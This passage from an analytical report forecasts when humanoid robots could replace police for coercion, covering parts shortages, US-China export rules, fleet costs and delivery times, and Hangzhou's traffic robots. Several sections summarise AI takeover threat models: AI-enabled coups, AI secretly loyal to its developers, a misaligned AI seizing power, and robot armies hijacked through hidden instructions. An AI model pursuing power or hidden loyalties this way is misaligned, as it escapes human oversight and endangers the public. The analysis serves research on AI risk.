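Suppliers can remedy this shortage by adding capacity. Denain and Rivière note that reducers need only micrometre accuracy, while computer chips need nanometre accuracy, and that reducers can be made without clean rooms. Suppliers' existing plans should at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, and a jump in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Robot makers that can't wait could use low-ratio joints instead, with some loss of precision and holding force.

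### Memory chips and skilled workers

For robot makers, the price of memory chips is a bigger problem than the supply. Unitree reported steep rises in memory prices in early 2026. Phone makers alone sell more than a billion devices a year, each with about as much memory as a small robot, so a million robots would add about a tenth of a percent to that demand. Robot makers would still have to pay whatever price data centres and phone makers set. More factories making existing kinds of chip would bring the price down, but they take years to build. In the meantime, designers can use less memory in each robot.

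Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The estimate for running them may be too low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. None of these figures includes the workers who make the parts. But China employs roughly a hundred million people in manufacturing, and most assembly jobs need only short training, which workers can complete while the factory is being built.

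Experienced machinists who can set up a thread grinder are harder to find. This is also a shortage of capacity, since training, automation and AI guidance would all help. If AI could direct novices as well as Forethought expects, it would relieve the shortage before robots could do the work themselves.

### Weak demand

A lack of useful work for robots now limits sales more than any shortage of parts. Counterpoint found that shows, entertainment, research and collecting training data still accounted for more than 60 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Factories took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent. TechNode put industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but "commercial" may include robots that companies rent out for performances. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve visitors in parks, shops and other public places.

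UBTECH's founder, quoted by the research institute MERICS, says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Suppose a factory worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and a 180,000-yuan Walker S3 works two shifts at half a person's speed. The robot would replace one worker and repay its price in 1.8 years, not counting repairs, electricity and supervision. Doubling its speed would shorten that to 0.9 years, as would halving its price.

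Investors have become more cautious. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites figures from the Chinese magazine Caixin showing that investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October. Leju suspended its stock market listing at the end of September. Several makers still depend on investors to pay for their research, so a long drop in investment could slow expansion even while shipments grow.

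Solving this problem would require either better control software and more durable hands, or a buyer, such as a government, that wants robots for reasons other than their productivity. More factories or better magnets would not solve it.

### Magnets and rare earths

Even making 10 million humanoids a year, with 4 kilograms of magnets in each, would take only about 12 percent of China's 2025 magnet output. Chinese robot makers can therefore expect to have enough magnets.

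Robot makers outside China have a smaller supply of magnets to draw on. If China produces 90 percent of the world's magnets, all other countries together make about 37,000 tonnes, and a million humanoids would take 11 percent of that. Car makers, wind turbine makers and armies compete for the same supply. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them, so a late licence can stop an assembly line.

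The main remedy is more mines, refineries and magnet plants outside China. Magnets made without heavy rare earths avoid part of the licensing problem. A new kind of magnet made from common elements would remove the dependence altogether, but other countries don't have to wait for one, since they know how to make today's magnets. They lack the plants, and above all the refineries, to make them on China's scale.

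### American restrictions and China's response

The trade dispute over robots grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 8 June the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies it considers linked to China's military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Trivium China's *Pentagon finally updates 1260H list* (2026) reports that the same update included YMTC and CXMT, two Chinese makers of memory chips. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers.

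China responded on 22 June by banning exports of military-related goods and materials to ten American companies and excluding 46 from government purchasing. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) judges the response largely symbolic. The ten companies include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the firms trying to build an American magnet supply, but they already had little chance of getting heavy rare earths or refining technology from China.

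A broader American measure followed on 28 July, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoids and quadrupeds, citing risks to national security (FCC, 2026). Most electronic devices need FCC approval before companies can sell them in the United States. The rule covers robots from every foreign country, but it exempts models already approved, and makers can apply for individual exceptions.

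The definition of "foreign-produced" could hurt American makers too. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a company avoids the label only if it manufactures the robot in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 percent of the component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up at least 40 percent of that cost. If they come from China, American parts can account for no more than 60 percent, so the robot counts as foreign-produced even if an American company designed and assembled it. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* also reports that the rule puts pressure on domestic makers.

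The U.S. ban on foreign-made humanoid robots causes only a small direct loss to Chinese makers. CNMRA estimates that they sold about 30 percent of their humanoids abroad in 2025 and that 30 percent of those exports went to North America, which makes North America about 9 percent of their humanoid sales. Older models can also stay on the market. An analyst in PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* expects no material effect on China's development of humanoids.

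Beijing accused the United States of protectionism, according to Fortune's *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (2026). On 30 November, China announced its own export controls on certain items related to legged robots, which take effect on 29 December. The official reason is that armies could use the items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The commerce ministry did not describe the controls as retaliation, and said it would approve applications that meet its requirements. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell on the news.

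China's export controls cover legged and wheeled robots above a limit of 65 to 80 kilograms, as well as complete joints and robot software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). The G1, the H1 and even the adult-sized Walker S3 weigh less than the limit. Foreign buyers could therefore still import most cheap Chinese humanoids without a licence, but foreign robot makers would need one to import complete joints.

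The remedy for those makers is to produce joints outside China, using known designs and materials. Converting an existing car-parts plant might take less than a year, but they would still need a source of grinding machines and magnets. Until then, American and European robots will probably cost more than Chinese ones, and their makers will find it harder to expand quickly.

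## Does the date of robotic coercion depend on discovery, production or something else?

Robotic coercion is the use of robots in place of police or soldiers to control people by force or threat. Its date depends partly on production, because a government would buy the robots from the same factories as everyone else and face the same shortages of reducers and grinding machines. It also depends on when robots can do the work and whether a government chooses to use them.

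### Why rulers need people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could secretly build AI loyal to themselves, or a few insiders could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as strategy and hacking. Only replacing soldiers and police would directly require large numbers of robots.

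A ruler could use the same technology to stay in power. MacAskill describes a dictator who suppresses uprisings with a police force and army of drones and robots that follow every order. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the possibility of revolution makes governments responsive even when nobody revolts. If a state could predict unrest and stop it early, that pressure would weaken.

Some of the work of coercion doesn't require robots. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has already dramatically reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Cameras and software can identify protesters but can't detain them, so a forecast about robots concerns the physical part of policing, which still takes people.

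One of the two main objections to the argument, from a reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, is that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. Such a person would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with goals its owner did not intend, to take power for itself. A ruler who believed this objection would keep more people in the security forces, which would delay robotic coercion but not make it impossible.

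The other objection is that robots need people to supervise and repair them, and those people can also refuse. How much this matters depends on how many people a robot force would need, which we can estimate along with the force's cost.

### What a robot police force would cost

England and Wales are a convenient example because the British government publishes detailed police figures. The choice does not imply that the government plans to use robotic coercion. The Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026) reports 145,886 full-time-equivalent officers at the end of March 2026.

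Nobody knows how many robots it would take to replace an officer. If an officer works about 1,700 hours a year, an equally capable robot working 20 hours a day could replace four officers. If the robots were slow, broke down often and spent half their time charging, it might take several to replace one officer. The table ranges from one robot per four officers to five robots per officer. It uses the starting price of UBTECH's adult-sized Walker S3, which is 180,000 yuan, or about £20,000 at nine yuan to the pound.

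| Robots per officer | Fleet | Purchase cost | Share of one year's police funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every four officers | 36,000 | £0.7 billion | 4% |
| One | 146,000 | £2.9 billion | 16% |
| Five | 729,000 | £14.6 billion | 79% |

The funding figure, £18.4 billion available to territorial police forces in 2026–27, comes from Home Office (2026) evidence to the body that reviews police pay.

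Robots also wear out and need repairs, so a yearly comparison is fairer. Todd assumes that a humanoid lasts three years and that repairs cost a third of its purchase price each year. He puts the cost of running its AI at up to $10 an hour in January 2025, falling by about two-thirds each year, which would bring it to about $1.10 by January 2027. We add one human supervisor for every ten robots and assume that each robot works the same 1,700 hours as an officer.

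| Yearly cost of one robot | |
|---|---|
| Purchase, spread over three years | £6,700 |
| Repairs | £6,600 |
| Electricity | £100 |
| Running the AI | £1,400 |
| A tenth of a supervisor | £5,900 |
| Total | £20,700 |

The median constable outside London earned £45,140 in 2025, including allowances. Employers also pay 35.3 percent of basic pay into the officer's pension, which brings the total to about £59,000 before payroll tax, training and equipment. One robot per officer would cost about a third as much as the officer, three would cost about the same, and five would cost 75 percent more.

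The robot's total is rough, but it is close to another estimate. *Humanoid Robots*, by the robot maker Robust AI, gives an illustrative case costing $26,000 a year, or a little under £20,000. That includes only $2,000 for supervision, which would be optimistic for police work.

By these figures, a robot that could replace one officer would be worth buying at any price up to about £78,000, or 700,000 yuan. Unitree's H1 went on sale for 650,000 yuan in 2023, before most of the fall in prices. A humanoid at that price would already have been worth buying if it could do a British constable's job, but the H1 couldn't, so its price hardly mattered.

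A robot's price matters more where police are paid less. Suppose an officer costs 150,000 yuan a year, an invented figure for a middle-income country. With the same assumptions about lifetime, repairs and supervision, a Walker S3 would cost about 147,000 yuan a year, so the government would save almost nothing. A lower price could change the government's decision, unless the ruler cared more about obedience than money.

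The Robot Report, a trade publication, calls cost the biggest hurdle for humanoids and cites a leading developer whose robots cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Its argument is about companies, which can often buy a specialised machine that does one job faster. In parcel sorting, for example, the best humanoids handle about 1,000 items an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised robots handle 1,300 to nearly 3,000.

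McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says that a humanoid must cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labour in most industries. The Walker S3 is already priced near the bottom of that range, at about $23,400 before tax. McKinsey also lists cost as the last problem makers must solve, after safety around people, running time and dexterity.

### How long would the factories need?

Money can't buy robots that factories have not yet built. If output grows at a steady rate, the time needed to deliver a fleet is

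years = ln(1 + g × N ÷ A) ÷ g

where N is the size of the fleet, A is the number of robots the buyer receives per year at the start, and g is the growth rate, equal to 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years.

Makers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000. Suppose one government could buy a tenth of world output, or 6,400 a year at first. If output doubles every 15 months, as the IDC forecast for 2030 implies, the continuous growth rate g is 0.55 a year. The government would then need ln(1 + 0.55 × 145,886 ÷ 6,400) ÷ 0.55, or 4.7 years, to buy a fleet of 145,886. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, close to the recent pace.

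| Robots per officer | Years if output doubles every 15 months | Years if output doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One for every four officers | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| One | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Five | 7.5 | 4.1 |

With no growth, the middle fleet would take 23 years. With growth, a fleet twenty times as large takes less than three times as long, so a large error in the number of robots per officer shifts the date by only a few years. The fastest growth may not be achievable. In the bottom right case, world output would reach nearly 9 million humanoids a year by late 2030, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible only after a sudden jump in demand and a rapid expansion of reducer production.

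China would need far more robots but could buy a larger share of the output. It officially has 2 million police officers, not counting auxiliaries on contract, according to China Change's *China's Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023). One Walker S3 for each officer would cost 360 billion yuan, or about $53 billion. If the government bought half of world output, delivery would take 6.4 years at the slower growth rate and 3.6 at the faster one. A state that can direct factories, land and credit might shorten that. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in a rapid industrial expansion in *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

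These periods start when the robots are good enough to buy, and a later start shortens them because the industry keeps growing in the meantime. If capable control software existed today, the one-per-officer fleet for England and Wales would be complete in about spring 2031 at the slower growth rate. If the software arrived in mid-2030, when IDC expects makers to ship 510,000 humanoids a year, the fleet would take another 1.7 years and be complete in early 2032. A delay of nearly four years in the software would therefore delay the fleet by less than one year.

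The date depends mostly on factory output if the software comes soon, and much less if it comes in the 2030s. If Bain's forecast of 6 million sales a year by 2035 is right, a tenth of world output would then supply the whole fleet in three months. But if robots stay clumsy, fewer companies will buy them, and output will grow more slowly than these forecasts assume.

### What a discovery is worth in months

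A new material that makes robots cheaper has the same effect on price as a certain amount of extra production. If it saves a fraction s of the robot's cost once, and cost otherwise falls by a fraction L with each doubling of cumulative output, then

doublings gained = ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − L)

We use a learning rate (L) of 15 percent, the midpoint of the 13 to 17 percent range estimated from Unitree's quadrupeds. At that rate, a 20 percent saving equals the cost reduction from ln(0.80) ÷ ln(0.85), or 1.4, doublings of cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles every year, the new material lowers the robot's cost today to what it would otherwise have reached in about 16 months.

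| One-off saving | Doublings gained | Months gained if output doubles every 7 months | Months gained if it doubles every year | Months gained if it doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% (battery cost halves) | 0.24 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 17% (battery, frame, magnet and reducer costs all halve) | 1.15 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 10 | 16 | 33 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 30 | 51 | 102 |

Even four breakthroughs at once would therefore bring the date forward by little more than a year if output doubled every year. Only halving the cost of the whole robot would bring it forward by several years, and no material in the earlier estimates would cut the cost by nearly that much.

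The wartime evidence suggests that about half of the measured learning would happen without extra production. This hardly changes the result when output is growing fast. If cost falls by 7 percent with each doubling of cumulative output and by a further 8.5 percent a year regardless of output, it still falls by about 15 percent in a year when cumulative output doubles. Discoveries are worth most when cumulative output barely grows, because only the yearly improvement remains, and a 20 percent saving is then worth two and a half years of that improvement.

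All these gains depend on price holding the buyer back. In the British example it doesn't, because the buyer could afford the robot at almost four times its present price. A 20 percent price cut would save about £2,700 a year per robot, while needing one supervisor for every five robots instead of every ten would add £5,900 to the annual cost of each. Software that let one person oversee more robots could be worth more to the buyer than any of the materials in the table.

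### What police robots do in 2026

Chinese police have begun to use robots on the street, mainly for traffic. On 1 May 2026, Hangzhou deployed 15 of them around West Lake and in its main shopping districts. Each is 1.88 metres tall, wears a police cap and reflective vest, and moves on four wheels. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them making traffic-police gestures in time with the lights, giving directions, and warning cyclists without helmets and drivers who stop over the line. They carry no guns and can't arrest anyone.

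If someone ignores three reminders, the robot also records the violation and sends the record to a police centre, according to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Any enforcement after that is up to people. A Hangzhou officer told the newspaper that the robots take over routine work and leave the police more time for accidents and emergencies.

The maker, SUPCON, says the robots work on their own from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between preset positions. But the same newspaper report gives only 647.7 total hours of service in roughly the first eight weeks. If that covers all 15 robots, each worked about 43 hours, or about 45 minutes a day. The number of warnings rose from 25,000 in late June to more than 170,000 in August, so the robots may have worked much more since then.

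SUPCON says the robots have helped reduce the monthly number of helmetless riders and stop-line violations by more than 40 percent, but Reuters could not verify the figure. Nearly 50 robots were at work in about eight cities by August, and the company expected almost 200 by the end of the year. China has 2 million officers, so 200 robots would be one for every 10,000 officers.

Newer deployments are similar. In Jingzhou, a robot called Xiao'an has directed traffic outside the old city's east gate since 3 October (People's Daily Online, *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei*, 2026). At the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November, police used a 1.78-metre humanoid from Deep Robotics that can patrol preset routes in heavy rain and in temperatures from −20 to 55 °C. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, quotes the company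 as recommending it for giving repetitive roadside advice. The company also says the robot turns fixed surveillance points into mobile ones, so robots like this could help with surveillance well before they could use force.

Police outside China have mostly used robots that an officer controls remotely, for tasks such as examining suspected bombs, and the officer makes the decisions. Chinese makers hope to export their traffic robots. An executive at AiMOGA, a robotics company backed by the car maker Chery, told Reuters that this would be more complicated than exporting a car, because the robots have to work with local police computer systems, be certified and comply with data-protection rules.

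### Judgement, hands and reliability

Traffic duty suits a robot because the rules are fixed, the place is familiar and a mistake does little harm. Even so, Hangzhou needed eleven months to prepare. The development team studied 28 intersections, collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data and went through four major upgrades. Police work also includes thousands of situations less predictable than a junction.

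Unitree, which has an incentive to promote its hardware, names AI models and dexterous hands as the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids. 郑 reported from Unitree's investor meeting in August that the company planned to spend nearly half the money from its share sale on research into robot "brains". McKinsey takes a similar view. A human hand can move in 20 to 27 independent ways, while most robot hands have fewer independently controlled joints. Humanoids also need billions of simulated attempts to learn a narrow task, and then perform poorly on a slightly different one.

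Reliability matters more when errors do more harm. SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy. If 5 percent of the 170,000 warnings were mistaken, 8,500 people were politely reminded of a rule they had not broken. The same error rate in arrests would seriously harm the people wrongly arrested and could provoke the unrest that a ruler wanted to prevent.

A brutal government might accept such errors. The first of McKinsey's obstacles is the lack of safety standards for humanoids that work near people. Agility's Digit robot still has to work partly apart from people in Amazon's warehouses, and an international standard for humanoids is still in preparation. A government that doesn't care about injuries could deploy robots without waiting for that standard, but this wouldn't make them more competent. A robot that misreads a crowd or falls on the stairs would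 fail the government too.

### Running time, the best case for discovery

Better batteries are the best reason to think that a new material could decide the date. The G1 carries a 2.5-kilogram battery that stores 0.42 kilowatt-hours and lasts one to two hours, according to the teardown that Wallstreetcn reports. McKinsey finds that most humanoids run for two to four hours, while working shifts last eight to twelve, and calls the battery "the primary blocker" to longer use. A price calculation doesn't account for this, because a cheaper robot would still stop in the middle of a shift.

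The value of longer running time depends on how many robots it takes to keep one on duty at all times:

robots per post = (running time + charging time) ÷ running time

A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for two can work only half the time, so each post needs two robots. If new cells stored twice as much energy at the same weight and still charged in two hours, the robot would run for four hours and each post would need 1.5 robots. Needing a quarter fewer robots would save as much as about 21 months of price decline if output doubles yearly. Measured in months of price decline, the better cells are worth seven times as much as halving the battery's price.

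But buyers can get most of this benefit without a discovery. With a spare battery that charges while the first one is in use, a single robot could cover the post almost continuously. The battery makes up 7.5 percent of the parts bill, so a spare costs far less than half a robot. McKinsey describes quick battery swaps and fast charging during breaks as practical solutions, and UBTECH has shown its Walker S2 changing its own battery. The buyer has to pay for chargers and spare packs, and accept some interruptions. A government without enough swapping stations could buy more robots and rotate them, which would cost more but require no new technology.

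Wheels also extend running time, because a wheeled robot uses no energy to stay upright and can carry a heavier battery. This may be one reason Hangzhou chose wheels for traffic duty. Longer running time matters most for a legged robot that has to climb stairs or patrol far from a charger.

A better battery also wouldn't stop joints like the G1's from overheating under heavy loads. A magnet with twice the energy product could roughly halve the heat for the same torque, if the motor's steel could carry the stronger field. Larger motors and fans also reduce overheating and use known materials, but they add weight.

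Discovery may also matter for robot hands. McKinsey expects that human-like dexterity will take breakthroughs in actuators and touch sensors, since today's actuators produce much less force for their size than muscle does. Some of those breakthroughs could be new materials, such as an artificial muscle or a tougher sensing skin. If nothing else worked, the date of robotic coercion would depend on finding such a material. But a better hand is of little use without software to control it, and many police tasks, including everything the Hangzhou robots do, don't require fingers.

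### The people a robot force would still need

A fleet of 146,000 robots would need about 14,600 supervisors at one for every ten robots. Repairs would cost roughly £960 million a year. If half of that went on technicians' pay, at £50,000 each, it would cover about 9,600 technicians. Together, the supervisors and technicians would number about 24,000, a sixth of the present number of officers, not counting the engineers who maintain the AI and the workers who make spare parts.

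A ruler would therefore still depend on people, but on fewer of them. A small group is easier to screen and to pay well, and its members might never have to face the people their robots control. But technicians are harder to replace than constables, and a few hundred technicians who refused to work could stop more robots than the same number of constables could stop patrols. This remaining check on the ruler would weaken if AI learned to supervise and repair the robots, so its strength depends on the same software as the rest of the forecast.

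Robots also bring a ruler new dangers. MacAskill warns that enemies or insiders could take over an automated army through hidden instructions, political subversion or a cyberattack. Such an attack is especially tempting because the attacker would control the army, not just disable it. A country that imported its robots would also depend on a foreign maker for parts and software updates. A ruler with a loyal human police force has little reason to take these risks.

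A ruler who doubts the loyalty of the police might accept robots that are expensive, clumsy and often out of service. Robotic coercion could then begin years before robots are as good as officers, because the robots would only have to be better than officers who might refuse an order. The ruler could make this decision suddenly, for example after a failed coup, and it can't be predicted from learning rates or production figures.
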